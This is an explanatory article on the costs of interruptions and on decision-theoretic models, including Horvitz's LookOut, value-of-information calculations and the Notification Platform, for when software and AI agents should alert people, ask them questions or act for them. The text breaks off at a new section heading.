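# When a System Should Interrupt a Person: Interruption Costs and the Timing of Questions from Software and AI Agents

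## What an interruption is and why software has to ration it

An interruption is a break in an unfinished task that the person intends to resume. It can come from a colleague, a ringing telephone or the person's own decision to look at something else. Software also interrupts people with e-mail alerts, calendar reminders and update prompts, and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks of many steps on a person's behalf) now do so with questions and permission requests. Psychologists and researchers in human–computer interaction have measured the harm these breaks cause and built systems meant to choose better moments for them.

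Research on interruption is older than the computer. The review of research in McFarlane and Latorella's *The Scope and Importance of Human Interruption in Human–Computer Interaction Design* (2002) begins with Bluma Zeigarnik, a student of the psychologist Kurt Lewin, who reported in 1927 that people recall the details of interrupted tasks better than those of uninterrupted ones. Most later findings are less favorable to interruption.

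An interruption is a break from a task that the person intends to resume. A clerk who stops entering data to read an e-mail has interrupted herself, because she means to go back to the data entry. A driver who talks on the phone is doing two things at once, which is not an interruption in this sense. Neither is dropping a task for good, because much of the disruption from an interruption comes from having to resume the task.

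### The stages of an interruption

*Preparing to resume an interrupted task* (Trafton, Altmann and colleagues, 2003) describes the stages of an interruption with an office example. Two colleagues are talking when the phone rings. Their conversation is the primary task, the one being interrupted, and the ringing is the signal. The person whose phone it is finishes a sentence, asks the colleague to wait and picks up. The time between the first ring and the start of the call is the interruption lag. The call is the interrupting task. When it ends, the person has to work out where the conversation left off. The time between the end of the call and the first step back into the conversation is the resumption lag.

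The primary task is not necessarily the more important one. The call may matter far more than the conversation, and someone expecting it may send the colleague away and promise to find them in twenty minutes.

Nobody avoids the resumption lag entirely, since experiments show a delay at each switch even between very simple tasks. The interruption lag is partly useful because it gives the person a moment to save a file or memorize what comes next, and office workers strongly tend to reach a logical stopping point before they attend to an interruption. Trafton and colleagues explain the lag's benefit with a theory of memory in which an intention fades unless the person keeps using it. Sometimes the person forgets the promise to the colleague and never returns to it, which is rude in an office and could be catastrophic on a flight deck.

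An alert takes up more of a person's time than reading it does, because even a notice that takes five seconds to read brings a lag before and after it. A telephone rings when somebody dials, whatever is going on in the room, but a designer can have a program delay its alert, give a warning first, or send nothing.

### Notifications, questions and approval requests

People who delegate work to software still get interrupted. McFarlane and Latorella point out that an agent working in the background has to interrupt its user to communicate at all. It can then present the user with one of three things, and the differences between them affect almost every later question about cost.

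Suppose an agent is booking a work trip to Lisbon while the traveller writes a report. If the agent tells her that the hotel has confirmed the room, that is a notification, which gives information and needs no reply. If it asks whether she prefers the morning or the evening flight, that is a clarifying question, which an agent asks to learn what the user wants. If it asks to buy a non-refundable ticket with the company card, that is an approval request, which asks a person to permit an action before the agent takes it.

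All three take her attention from the report, and after each she has to find her place again. She has to glance at a message even to decide not to read it.

Beyond that, the three interruptions differ. She can leave the hotel notice until the evening and lose nothing, though a notice that the flight now leaves an hour earlier quickly loses its value. The question about flights takes more effort. She may have to form a preference before she can state one, and in the meantime the agent must either wait or guess. If it guesses wrong, somebody has to undo the booking. She can answer the approval request with a single click, but first she has to check which flight it is and judge whether the fare is reasonable and whether the dates might still change. Reading a notification carelessly seldom does much harm, whereas carelessly approving an action can lead to the worst harm that action can do. An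 agent can reasonably treat an unanswered question as permission to use its best guess, but it has to treat an unanswered approval request as a refusal, because otherwise the request has no point.

Real systems blur these distinctions. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* uses the LookOut scheduling assistant as its test case. LookOut could ask whether the user wanted an appointment and create one if the user said "sure" or "do it", so a single exchange both established what the user wanted and authorised the action.

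### Attention as the scarce resource

Software has to ration these messages because their demands on attention add up, even though each may be worth sending on its own. Herbert Simon's *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World* (1971) argued that information consumes the attention of the people who receive it. He introduced the idea with his neighbours' rabbits, explaining that a world rich in rabbits is short of lettuce (Conversable Economist, *Economics of Information Overload*, 2015). He concluded that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention", and that people therefore need to allocate attention efficiently among the many sources that might consume it (quoted in Deeshaa, *Herbert Simon — Information consumes attention*, 2015).

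Simon's argument implies that a message has to be worth more than whatever the recipient would otherwise have done with the same attention, not just worth knowing. The sender usually cannot see what the recipient would be doing instead. No single sender sees the total number of messages either, so ten programs that each send a modest number of useful alerts can together ruin a working day.

McFarlane and Latorella describe how interruptions add up in the Aegis combat system on United States Navy ships. A team of 30 to 35 sailors runs each ship's combat centre, using an alert tool much like an e-mail program that is always open. Many automated systems send messages and time-critical assignments to it. This traffic had grown exponentially over 25 years, and every improvement that gave the sailors more of the information they needed also interrupted them more. Operators had come to receive several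 alerts in a typical minute, and the Navy had concluded that without a better interface its ships would not stay fully capable of their missions.

Software should still interrupt people sometimes. Alerts exist because people are bad at watching many sources at once, and a reliable alert spares its user the work of checking. Speier, Valacich and Vessey, whose 1997 experiments McFarlane and Latorella review, found that interruptions even improved performance on simple tasks, apparently because they made people concentrate harder on work that had left their minds free to wander. On complex tasks, performance fell as interruptions became more frequent.

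### The dispute between agents and direct manipulation

Research on when software should interrupt people owes a good deal to a debate about whether software should take the initiative at all. Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland and Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory debated this at two conferences in early 1997. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) includes excerpts.

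Shneiderman argued for direct manipulation, a term he had coined in 1982 for interfaces in which the user points at visible objects, each action is quick and reversible, and the result appears within about a tenth of a second. His FilmFinder program showed a large collection of films as dots on a chart, which the user filtered with sliders for length or popularity. He argued that people who cause every step themselves can predict what the system will do, can take responsibility for the outcome, and notice things that no programmer would have thought to look for. In a display of some 4,700 young offenders' cases, for example, odd lines of dots that his team first took for a bug turned out to be drug arrests, all from one county and on the same charge.

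Maes argued that computer users would have to delegate because they had more and more tasks to keep track of, the web changed constantly and had no order that a chart could show, and most new users had no training. Her agents were programs that learned a user's habits, kept running while the user did other things, and offered help without waiting for a command. One of them, Letizia, looked ahead from the web page a person was reading for linked pages that might interest them. Another, Kasbah, sold second-hand goods on its owner's instructions, such as asking $12 for a CD, never going below $9, and taking up to two months to sell it. Maes was comfortable giving up control over the details, just as she was comfortable letting a mechanic decide how to fix her car.

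Much of the disagreement between Maes and Shneiderman about control came from how much harm a mistake could do. Maes said that she had deliberately worked on problems where errors do little harm, such as a web agent suggesting a dull page. When a questioner raised medical systems and cockpits, Shneiderman replied that operators tend to switch off automatic systems they cannot predict, and that in an emergency they may switch off something that would have helped. By the end, Maes called the two approaches complementary and insisted that users must be able to bypass an agent. Shneiderman accepted adaptive methods so long as they worked out of sight and left the visible interface predictable.

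Neither of them gave much attention to the disruption a suggestion itself can cause. The issue hardly arises under pure direct manipulation, because the software waits for the user, but it arises constantly with agents. Suggesting a dull web page does little harm if the suggestion sits in a list until the user looks, and more if it appears when the user is in the middle of a difficult paragraph.

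Other researchers studied the problem in terms of mixed-initiative systems, in which either the person or the software may start an action or a conversation. Marti Hearst, who introduced the essays by Allen, Horvitz and colleagues in *Mixed-Initiative Interaction*, presented the idea as a more productive way to frame the quarrel. She described a flexible strategy in which each party, human or computer, contributes what it does best at the most appropriate time. Horvitz, who worked at Microsoft Research, counted poor timing among the main faults of existing agents, along with bad guesses about what users want and too little attention to the costs and benefits of acting. He proposed using decision theory to have the program weigh those costs and benefits explicitly before it did anything.

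### Expected utility in plain words

The tool he borrowed is expected utility. A utility is a number for how good or bad an outcome is for the person concerned. The expected utility of a choice is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome. The rule is to make the choice with the highest expected utility.

Take a program that has learned that a colleague's three o'clock meeting has moved to another building. It cannot tell whether she already knows. Suppose that reading an alert and getting back to work costs her 4 minutes, and that if she does not know about the move, the alert saves her a wasted walk of 20 minutes. There are two possible outcomes of sending it. If she did not know, she comes out 16 minutes ahead, and if she did, she is 4 minutes behind. Say the chance that she does not know is 30 per cent. The expected utility of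 the alert, counted in minutes, is then

0.3 × 16 + 0.7 × (−4) = 4.8 − 2.8 = 2.

The program should send the alert because she gains an average of 2 minutes from it, compared with zero if it sends nothing. That average is over many occasions like this one, and she will never gain exactly 2 minutes on any of them.

Small changes in the inputs reverse the answer. If the chance that she does not know is only 10 per cent, the sum is 1.6 − 3.6, a loss of 2 minutes, and the program should not send the alert. If the chance stays at 30 per cent but the same alert arrives when she is deep in concentration, so that she loses 8 minutes to it instead of 4, the sum is 3.6 − 5.6, again a loss of 2. But waiting for a better moment is risky, because an alert that arrives after she has set off for the wrong building saves her much less time.

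The hard part of this calculation is estimating the probability, the benefit and the cost, and expressing the benefit and the cost in the same unit. Minutes work well enough for a wasted walk but badly for irritation or an error in a contract, so Horvitz places every outcome on a single scale from zero to one. The calculation is also done separately for each message, so fifty alerts in a day could each pass the test and together still create what Simon called a poverty of attention, unless the cost figure rises as alerts accumulate.

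### What there is to measure

Interruptions have several kinds of cost. Lost time is the easiest to measure. Errors can matter more: in a flight simulator study by Latorella that McFarlane and Latorella report, airline pilots' procedures were about 53 per cent more likely to contain errors when an air traffic instruction interrupted them. Unpredictable and uncontrollable interruptions cause stress, which can harm performance even after the interruption ends. Annoyance is harder to measure, and loss of trust may be the most serious cost, since a user who has stopped believing alerts, or has switched them off, will miss an important one. Researchers study these costs in different ways. Decision models work out what a system should do given the costs, but cannot show what the costs are. Laboratory experiments can show that an interruption caused a delay or an error, but usually on an artificial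 task in which the participant has no stake. Field studies observe real work, where it is much harder to separate the effect of an interruption from everything else that happened that day. Sensing systems use signals such as typing or a calendar to estimate how costly an interruption would be for one person right now, and they are only as good as the measure of cost that researchers use to check them. Many experiments on AI agents put the questions to simulated users, usually language models, which makes thousands of trials affordable but leaves out the person whose attention is being interrupted. Studies of people working with agents include that person, but they are smaller and more expensive.

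## Decision models of whether to act, ask or do nothing

A program that can act for a person has a harder choice than one that can only send alerts. Suppose it detects signs that someone reading an e-mail is about to add a meeting to her calendar. It can open the calendar, ask whether to open it, or do nothing. Horvitz's 1999 model compares these options by expected utility, and much of the later work on questions from agents has kept its structure.

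### Acting or doing nothing

The model covers one goal at a time, written G, such as scheduling a meeting. The program cannot observe whether the person has this goal, so it estimates the probability of G from evidence E, such as the words of the e-mail. This probability is written p(G|E), or p in the formulas below.

She either has the goal or does not, and the program either acts or does not, so there are four possible outcomes. Horvitz gives each one a utility between zero and one:

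- u(A,G), when the program acts and she has the goal
- u(A,¬G), when the program acts and she does not have the goal
- u(¬A,G), when the program does nothing and she has the goal
- u(¬A,¬G), when the program does nothing and she does not have the goal

Multiplying each utility by its probability gives the two expected utilities:

Acting: p × u(A,G) + (1 − p) × u(A,¬G)

Doing nothing: p × u(¬A,G) + (1 − p) × u(¬A,¬G)

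Plotted against p, each of these is a straight line. The line for acting normally rises with p, because help is worth more when she is more likely to want it, and the line for doing nothing normally falls. They cross at a threshold probability, p*. The program should act when p is above p* and leave her alone when p is below it.

Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton (2013), in *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information*, which they had presented at a conference in 1991, gave a compact formula for this threshold. They were writing about programs for medical diagnosis, but the algebra is the same:

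p* = C / (C + B)

B is the benefit of acting when the user has the goal, u(A,G) − u(¬A,G). C is the cost of acting when the user does not, u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G). The threshold is 0.5 if an unwanted action does as much harm as a wanted one does good, and 0.9 if the harm is nine times as great as the good.

In an example with invented numbers, acting is worth 1.0 if she has the goal and 0.1 if she does not. Doing nothing is worth 0.3 if she has the goal, because she must do the work herself, and 0.9 if she does not. Then B is 0.7, C is 0.8, and the threshold is 0.8/1.5, or about 0.53.

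Circumstances change the threshold even when the program's estimate of her goal stays the same. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action does more harm when she is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold. It does less harm on a large screen, where a calendar window covers less of what she is reading, so the threshold falls. The threshold also falls when she is in a hurry, because having to do the work herself is then worse for her. If the value of that outcome drops from 0.3 to 0.1 in the example, the threshold falls from 0.53 to 0.47.

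### Asking as a third option

To include asking, Horvitz adds two more utilities: u(D,G) for starting a dialogue with someone who has the goal, and u(D,¬G) for starting one with someone who does not. A needless question usually does less harm than a needless action. But someone who does want the service would usually prefer to have it without being asked first. The line for asking therefore starts above the line for acting and ends below it. With 0.8 and 0.7 as the invented utilities of asking, the three options look like this:

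| Option | She has the goal | She does not | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 − 0.6p |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 + 0.1p |
| Act | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 + 0.9p |

Doing nothing and asking are equally good when 0.9 − 0.6p = 0.7 + 0.1p, so p = 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29. Asking and acting are equally good when 0.7 + 0.1p = 0.1 + 0.9p, so p = 0.75. The program should therefore do nothing when p is below 0.29, ask when it is between 0.29 and 0.75, and act when it is above 0.75. At p = 0.5, asking is worth 0.75, doing nothing 0.6 and acting 0.55.

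If the user is busy and each interruption lowers the value of asking by an extra 0.1, the range of p in which asking is best shrinks to between 0.43 and 0.63. Without that reduction, asking beats the next best option by at most about 0.17, at p = 0.53. If the extra reduction is larger than 0.17, asking is never best, and the program again chooses only between acting and doing nothing, with a single threshold at 0.53.

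That last result assumes that the program can act without disturbing her, but many actions do disturb people. A calendar that opens over the page she is reading also interrupts her. If asking and acting both lose 0.1, asking is best between 0.43 and 0.75, so only the lower threshold moves. Her being busy is then a reason to leave her alone more often, but not a reason to act without asking. A designer who counts interruption only against questions will build an agent that acts without asking more often when people are busier.

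The same reasoning works for more than three options. In *Proactive Service Agents*, a survey of agents that offer help unprompted, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) prove that if each option's expected utility is a straight line in p, the best choice at any p is the option with the highest line. The best choice changes only where the highest lines cross, and an option whose line is never highest is never chosen, as with asking for the busy user. They caution against assuming that asking, offering a draft and acting always form a scale from least to most intrusive.

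### LookOut and the twelve principles

Horvitz included the model in a list of twelve principles for mixed-initiative systems. The first is that automation should offer real value over what people can do by direct manipulation. The next four concern the decision. The system should allow for uncertainty about the user's goals, time its services to suit the user's attention, weigh costs and benefits before acting, and use dialogue to settle the uncertainties that matter. Four more limit the harm from mistakes. Users should be able to start and stop the service easily, wrong guesses should have minor consequences, the program should do less when it is less sure, and users should be able to finish or correct its work. The last three are that the system should behave politely, remember recent exchanges, and keep learning from the user's behavior.

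LookOut, the scheduling assistant, ran inside Microsoft's Outlook e-mail program. Horvitz and his colleagues trained a text classifier on about 1,000 messages, half of them about scheduling. When the user opened a message, the classifier estimated the probability that she would want to see her calendar or make an appointment. If the probability was below the lower of LookOut's two thresholds, it did nothing, although she could still click its icon. If the probability was between the thresholds, it asked. If the probability was above the higher threshold, it read the message for a date and time, opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for her to check. When it could not find an exact time, it did less and showed a whole day, week or month.

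LookOut came with default utilities. Users could change them, or skip utilities altogether and set the two thresholds directly.

Horvitz also had to decide how long LookOut should wait after a message opened before making its offer. He recorded how long several people spent on a message before they opened the calendar themselves. The time grew with the length of the message along an S-shaped curve, and all the delays in his sample plot were under about ten seconds. LookOut used a default curve from these studies to wait until the person had probably finished reading. It could also learn each user's own pattern or wait for a fixed time the user had chosen. This method doesn't account for what a person loses when a message has to wait, which matters more for urgent alerts than for an offer to open a calendar.

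LookOut withdrew a question if the user ignored it. In one mode, an animated character asked the question aloud, waited, made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. It waited longer when the probability that she wanted help was higher, or when it heard her say something like "hmmm". In the model, withdrawing ignored questions raises the utility of asking a user who doesn't want help. If that utility rises from 0.7 to 0.8 in the worked example, asking becomes worthwhile once the probability that she wants help reaches 0.17, instead of 0.29. A program that withdraws ignored questions can therefore offer help in cases where a question that demanded an answer would not be worth asking.

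Horvitz does not report a trial comparing LookOut with a simpler rule. LookOut shows that a working program can use the model, but not that users benefited from the program.

### What an answer is worth

Horvitz treats a question as an option with two utilities of its own. A more general method works out the value of a question from the decisions it could change. This is the value of information, which is how much better the best decision is expected to become once the question has been answered. For a question q with possible answers y, and available actions a,

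VOI(q) = Σ P(y) × max EU(a | y) − max EU(a)

The value of asking a question, VOI(q), is the expected utility of acting after hearing the answer, minus the expected utility of the best action the agent could take now. To calculate the first quantity, the agent finds the best action for each possible answer and averages the expected utilities of those actions, weighted by how likely each answer is. If c is the cost of asking, the question is worth asking only when VOI(q) is greater than c. An agent with several possible questions should ask the one for which VOI(q) exceeds c by the most.

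An agent booking a trip to Lisbon can choose flights at 8 a.m., 2 p.m. and 7 p.m. From past trips, it estimates the chances that the traveller wants each one at 60, 30 and 10 per cent. If it doesn't ask, it will book the 8 a.m. flight and be wrong 40 per cent of the time. If it asks which flight she wants, it will book the right one whatever she answers, so the question is worth 0.4 times the cost of a wrong booking.

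Suppose the question takes three minutes of her attention. If the ticket is refundable and she can change it in five minutes, the answer would save her two minutes on average, so the agent should guess. If the ticket is non-refundable and a mistake would take up an hour of her time, the answer would save her 24 minutes on average, so the agent should ask. With the non-refundable ticket, a vaguer question, such as "Morning or later?", would save her only 18 minutes on average, because if she says "later", the agent would book the 2 p.m. flight and still have one chance in four of being wrong.

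The agent is 60 per cent sure of the 8 a.m. flight in both cases, but it should ask only about the non-refundable ticket. A rule based only on confidence treats both cases the same. If the agent asks whenever its confidence is below 80 per cent, it bothers her unnecessarily about the refundable ticket. If the cut-off is 50 per cent, it buys the non-refundable one on a guess. Even an agent that is 95 per cent sure should ask if a mistake would lose her more than an hour, because a 5 per cent chance of losing an hour is an expected loss of three minutes, which is how long the question takes.

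The earlier worked example fits the same formula. Given a truthful answer, the program could act if she has the goal, worth 1.0, and do nothing if she does not, worth 0.9. Asking scored 0.2 less in each case, so the cost of the question, c, is 0.2. The program should then ask when the probability that she has the goal is between c/B and 1 − c/C, which is again 0.29 to 0.75. If both stakes, B and C, double while c stays the same, the range widens to 0.14 to about 0.88. Tang and colleagues point out that a fixed probability threshold need not be optimal when the quality of the help or the risk of the action varies from case to case.

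A question also has no value if no answer to it would change what the agent does, however uncertain the agent is. Asking the traveller whether the trip is for work or pleasure wastes her time if the agent would book the same flight either way. A rule that rewards questions simply for reducing uncertainty can therefore favour useless ones. *Value of Information* (2026) applies the formula to language-model agents, and *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) compares it with a rule that rewards reducing uncertainty.

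People seem to follow roughly the same logic when deciding whether to ask a question. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) gave 125 people scenes such as a bartender hearing a customer ask what drinks there are. When the menu was long, participants were more likely to ask what the customer wanted if they didn't know what kind of drink the customer preferred. When the menu was short, participants tended to list everything. In a second experiment with 120 people, a friend asked for a pot from the cabinet in a kitchen with one, two or three cabinets. Other scenes had higher stakes, such as breaking down a door with a sledgehammer.

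On a scale of 0 to 100, uncertainty raised the rated likelihood of asking by about 20 points. Having three cabinets instead of two made no difference, so people seemed to treat any real doubt as a reason to consider asking. Higher stakes raised the rating by about 4 points, a small effect in the direction the formula predicts. The scenes were imagined, and the experimenters did not vary the cost of asking, the part of the formula that matters most to the person interrupted.

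### The Bayesian Receptionist

*Conversation as Action Under Uncertainty* (Paek and Horvitz, 2013), a conference paper from 2000, applies these ideas to spoken conversation. Its prototype, the Bayesian Receptionist, handled requests people normally make at the front desks on Microsoft's campus. It tracked four uncertainties: whether the person was attending to it, which words she had said, what she meant, and whether the two of them were engaged in the same activity. Networks of linked probabilities combined evidence from a speech recognizer, a language parser and a camera used to estimate whether she was looking at the screen.

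In one example, a visitor says he has come to see Fred Smith and asks the system to contact Smith. The speech recognizer garbles the second half of the request. The system still assigns a high probability to the goal of visiting someone and infers that the conversation is probably going well, so it acts, telling the visitor it will call Smith. A program that required a clean transcript would have asked him to repeat himself unnecessarily.

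When it was less sure, the receptionist could check its guess with "You want a shuttle, right?", admit that it might have misheard, or ask for a repeat while offering a guess. Each option had its own utility. It then used the value of information to decide what to ask about. If the trouble was with the sound, for example, it might suggest a different microphone or ask whether other people had come into the room. The camera also helped it tell a request from a remark addressed to someone else, which a clarifying question could do only by interrupting that conversation.

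### Probabilities that mislead

The rule's decisions are only as good as the numbers it uses. Its probabilities must be calibrated, so that when the program estimates 0.8, the person has the goal in about 80 per cent of cases.

LookOut's probabilities could be poorly calibrated, because half of its training messages had to do with scheduling and the share in a real inbox may be much lower. If the real share is one message in ten, a classifier trained on an even mix, with no correction for the difference, will give 0.8 to messages for which the true probability is about 0.31. With the utilities in the table, the program would then open the calendar without asking when the true probability is barely high enough to justify a question. Horvitz does not describe a correction, but LookOut also stored examples from each user's own mail and could retrain on them, which should reduce the problem.

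The receptionist instead lowered the utility of assuming that it knew a visitor's goal if the visitor kept correcting its guesses, which made it more likely to ask. This works without a better classifier, but it depends on feedback. Tang and colleagues point out that a program gets feedback when people reject its offers of help, but when it stays silent it gets none on whether help was needed. Its record of mistakes therefore contains many unwanted offers and few missed chances to help, and a program that learns from this record alone may offer help too rarely.

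### Utilities that nobody has measured

Few people could assign a value between zero and one to an unwanted calendar window. Paek and Horvitz suggest getting these values from psychological experiments or by asking users. The cost of interrupting a particular person is even harder to estimate because it changes with what she is doing.

Designers can be wrong even about which kind of mistake is worse. *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?* (Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett, 2019) tested two versions of an assistant that, much like LookOut, highlighted meeting requests in e-mails. Each version misjudged 10 of 20 messages. One made eight false alarms and missed two requests, and the other made two false alarms and missed eight. The researchers expected people to prefer the version with fewer false alarms, as practitioners generally believed, but found the opposite. Among the 325 participants who passed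 the attention checks, those who used the version with more false alarms rated its accuracy about 13 percentage points higher than the other group rated theirs, and they were more willing to use it.

Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that the reason is the effort needed to recover from each mistake. A user can ignore a needless highlight, but she has to schedule a missed meeting by hand. The comparison is imperfect because, judging by the counts, 7 of the 20 messages contained a meeting request in one version and 13 in the other, so one group also had more scheduling to do. A highlight also hardly interrupts anyone, and people might well feel differently about eight needless questions spoken aloud by an animated character.

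Horvitz argues that people don't have to state the unknown utilities, because setting the two thresholds implies them. Someone who chooses 0.29 and 0.75 is in effect treating a missed chance to help as 3.5 times as bad as a question, and an unwanted action as four times as bad. In another experiment, Kocielnik and colleagues gave some people a slider that traded false alarms against misses. About 87 per cent of them moved it, and people with the slider felt more in control. This does not show that they picked the setting that served them best.

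Like any fixed threshold, one set by the user works well enough when most mistakes are about equally serious, as with meeting requests. But if an agent both files e-mails and spends money, a single setting would be far too cautious for filing or far too bold for spending, so users would need at least a separate setting for each kind of action.

Tsvilodub and colleagues note that wasting someone's time and breaking down the wrong door differ in kind and have no obvious common unit, so some harms may not belong on a single scale. Tang and colleagues respond by excluding some actions from the comparison. An agent may not take an action that the person has not authorized, or one with more than a small chance of severe harm, however high its expected utility. It may still ask for permission. In the worked example, an agent that was 95 per cent sure would normally act, but without permission it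 should ask, as it should at every probability above 0.29. They add that permission must come from a verified act of consent, so an agent cannot infer it from the fact that the person has usually said yes before.

### Costs that add up

The rule subtracts the cost of a question from the value of its answer, which treats that cost as fixed. Heckerman and colleagues make this assumption explicit by supposing that if every outcome of a gamble improves by the same amount, the sure sum a person would accept in its place rises by exactly that amount. This is reasonable for small payments but much less so for attention, because a fifth question in an hour may be more disruptive than the first.

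The cost of an interruption also depends on what else needs the person's attention. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers several tasks that share one person's attention. An agent that looks for missing information itself leaves her free to help with the other tasks. If it does ask her, it can often do other work while it waits for a reply.

A system can allow for this by limiting the total cost of interruptions. Tang and colleagues show how such a limit becomes an extra cost added to each question, set high enough to keep the total within the limit. This narrows the range in which asking is best, as the busy user's extra cost did. The limit is one answer to Simon's poverty of attention, but someone still has to decide where to set it.

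### Questions that help only together

The usual calculation also assumes that the agent will ask one question and then act. This is called a myopic analysis, and it can undervalue questions that are useful only in combination.

Suppose an agent does not know which of two dates or which of two airports a traveller wants, and all four combinations are equally likely. The right booking saves her an hour, and a wrong one takes her an hour to undo. With no information, the agent should not book. If it asks only about the date or only about the airport, it still has an even chance of getting the other wrong, so booking saves her no time on average, the same as not booking. Each question alone therefore has no value and fails the test. But if each takes four minutes, asking both and then booking leaves her 52 minutes ahead.

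Checking every possible sequence of questions would solve the problem, but the number of sequences grows exponentially. Heckerman and colleagues proposed a shortcut for cases where no single question is worth its cost. The program ranks the questions by their individual net value and evaluates the first two together, then the first three, and so on. If any such group is worth its cost, the program asks the first question in the ranking and recalculates using the answer. For large groups, a statistical approximation makes the calculation manageable. In *Uncertainty as a Planning Signal* (2026), a dialogue agent judges possible questions by their effect over the rest of the conversation.

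Myopic analysis may do little harm in practice. Heckerman and colleagues cite a 1968 study in which it did not significantly reduce the accuracy of a program that diagnosed congenital heart disease, and Paek and Horvitz used it in the receptionist as a reasonable approximation. But patients expect to have several tests, while someone in the middle of other work may not put up with several questions. An agent that works out that it needs both the date and the airport can ask for them in one message and interrupt the user once instead of twice.

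## Decision models of when to deliver an alert and how long to wait

A program that has a message worth showing still has to decide when to show it. The models of acting, asking and doing nothing use the cost of an interruption at one moment, but that cost can drop within a minute if the person finishes a paragraph or puts down the phone. Meanwhile, the message may be losing value. *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, 1999) shows how a program could weigh the cost of interrupting against the value lost by waiting, with e-mail as the main example.

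### What an alert costs now

The program first estimates what the person is doing. Horvitz and colleagues listed states of attention such as concentrated writing, browsing, a meeting in the office, casual conversation and travel, and built a network of linked probabilities that estimates how likely each state is. Its evidence includes the person's calendar, the time of day, approaching deadlines, sound in the room, the program in use, and typing and mouse movements. A more detailed version also uses its previous estimate, since someone who was in a meeting a minute ago is probably still there.

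Each kind of alert has a cost in each state. The expected cost of alerting, ECA, averages those costs and gives more weight to the likelier states:

ECA = Σ C(A, F) × p(F|E)

C(A, F) is the cost of alert A to a person in state F, and p(F|E) is the probability of that state given the evidence E.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 50 per cent chance the user is writing, a 30 per cent chance she is browsing and a 20 per cent chance she is talking to a visitor. A pop-up with a chime would cost her $2.00, $0.20 and $1.20 in these states. The expected cost is $1.00 + $0.06 + $0.24, or $1.30. A quieter alert would cost less. So would one that disappears by itself, because she wouldn't have to close a window covering her text.

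### What an alert gains

An alert is useful because it gets a message read sooner. Horvitz and colleagues sort messages into classes by how quickly they lose value, and a program estimates the probability that a new message belongs to each class. The expected criticality, EC, is the average rate of loss:

EC = Σ C(H) × p(H|E)

C(H) is the loss per minute for a message of class H. If a message is equally likely to be an urgent one that loses 9 cents a minute or an ordinary one that loses 1 cent, its expected criticality is 5 cents a minute.

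But people check their e-mail without being told to. The alert therefore saves only the time between now and the moment she would have looked anyway. Horvitz and colleagues call the time between one unprompted check and the next the inspection interval, and the program estimates it from her habits and what she is doing. When the rate of loss is constant, their formula for the expected value of transmitting an alert, EVTA, simplifies to

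EVTA = EC × (expected minutes until she would next check)

The net value of the alert, NEVA, is what remains after subtracting its cost:

NEVA = EVTA − ECA

The program should send the alert when NEVA is above zero. If she would next check her mail in 40 minutes, the alert is worth 40 × 5 cents, or $2.00, and its net value is $0.70. If she would check in 10 minutes, it is worth $0.50, and sending it would leave her 80 cents worse off. For the same message and the same state of concentration, an alert is therefore more likely to be worthwhile the less often a person checks her inbox.

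This calculation leaves out the time the message has already waited, because an alert cannot recover it, but includes the time since her last check, because that changes the estimate of when she will look next. Suppose she checks after either 20 or 60 minutes, with equal probability. Just after a check, the expected time until the next one is 40 minutes. If 25 minutes then pass without another check, the interval must be 60 minutes, so 35 minutes remain.

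### Grouping messages

A message that isn't worth an alert alone may be worth including in a combined one. Horvitz and colleagues add up the values of the messages and subtract the cost of a single alert about all of them:

NEVA = Σ EVTA(M) − ECA(n)

Here M is each message in turn, and ECA(n) is the cost of an alert that covers n messages. This cost rises with n because a longer alert takes more effort to read, but each added message normally adds less than the cost of a separate interruption.

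Suppose each message is worth 60 cents to a user, and an alert costs her $1.20 plus 10 cents for each message in it. An alert with one message leaves her 70 cents worse off, one with two leaves her 20 cents worse off, and one with three leaves her 30 cents better off. If the program already has good reason to interrupt her about something urgent, it should include the minor messages too, since each adds 60 cents of value and 10 cents of cost.

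The sum assumes that the messages are independent. Horvitz and colleagues warn that it may overstate the value of a group, because messages that arrive close together often concern the same thing. If the third message in the example answers the questions in the first two, the group might be worth only 60 cents, and the combined alert would lose her 90 cents. The sum can also understate the value. A note that a client is arriving a day early and a note that the samples are late may matter far more together than separately.

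The formula also doesn't specify how long to hold the first message in case more arrive that could be delivered with it. Field trials of batched notifications have tested this choice on real users.

### Priorities and the Notification Platform

These formulas require a criticality value for each message. Priorities, a family of prototypes that worked with Microsoft Outlook, estimated it from the message's text and header. Its classifier used clues such as whether the sender had written to the recipient alone or to a list, the sender's rank in the organization relative to the recipient's, phrases like "as soon as possible", future dates, direct questions and signs of junk mail.

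Horvitz and colleagues trained one classifier on about 1,500 messages, roughly half high priority and half low, and tested it on another 250 of each. A user had picked the test messages from a large inbox, and hand-picked examples probably include fewer doubtful cases than ordinary mail. In another test, one of the researchers scored the criticality of 200 messages, received over three days, from 1 to 100. These scores correlated strongly with the program's (0.9), but they came from one judge who had helped build the system. A high correlation also shows only that the program puts messages in roughly the right order. The alerting rule depends on the actual cost of delay, so a program that ranks messages perfectly but estimates twice the true cost for each one will send too many alerts.

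An early version of Priorities circulated widely inside Microsoft. It could play different sounds for different levels of criticality, open an important message on the screen, or forward it to a phone or pager when the user had been away from the office for a while. A more advanced version, Priorities-Attend, applied the net value rule with a hand-built model of the user's attention. Horvitz and colleagues do not report testing whether either version reduced interruptions or helped people work.

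Horvitz, Kadie and colleagues (2003), in *Models of Attention in Computing and Communication*, extended the rule to several devices and several kinds of message, including instant messages, news and stock prices. Their Notification Platform calculated a dollar value for every style of alert on every device and chose the option with the highest value. It lowered the value of an option for information lost on a small screen and for the chance that the user would miss the alert, then subtracted the cost of disruption. In one example, where the user was most probably concentrating on solo work, only two instant messages were worth delivering, and one of them was best delivered as a large desktop notice with a sound. The costs of disruption came from default settings that users could adjust with sliders, so the dollar values could be no more accurate than those settings.

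### Holding an alert with a time limit

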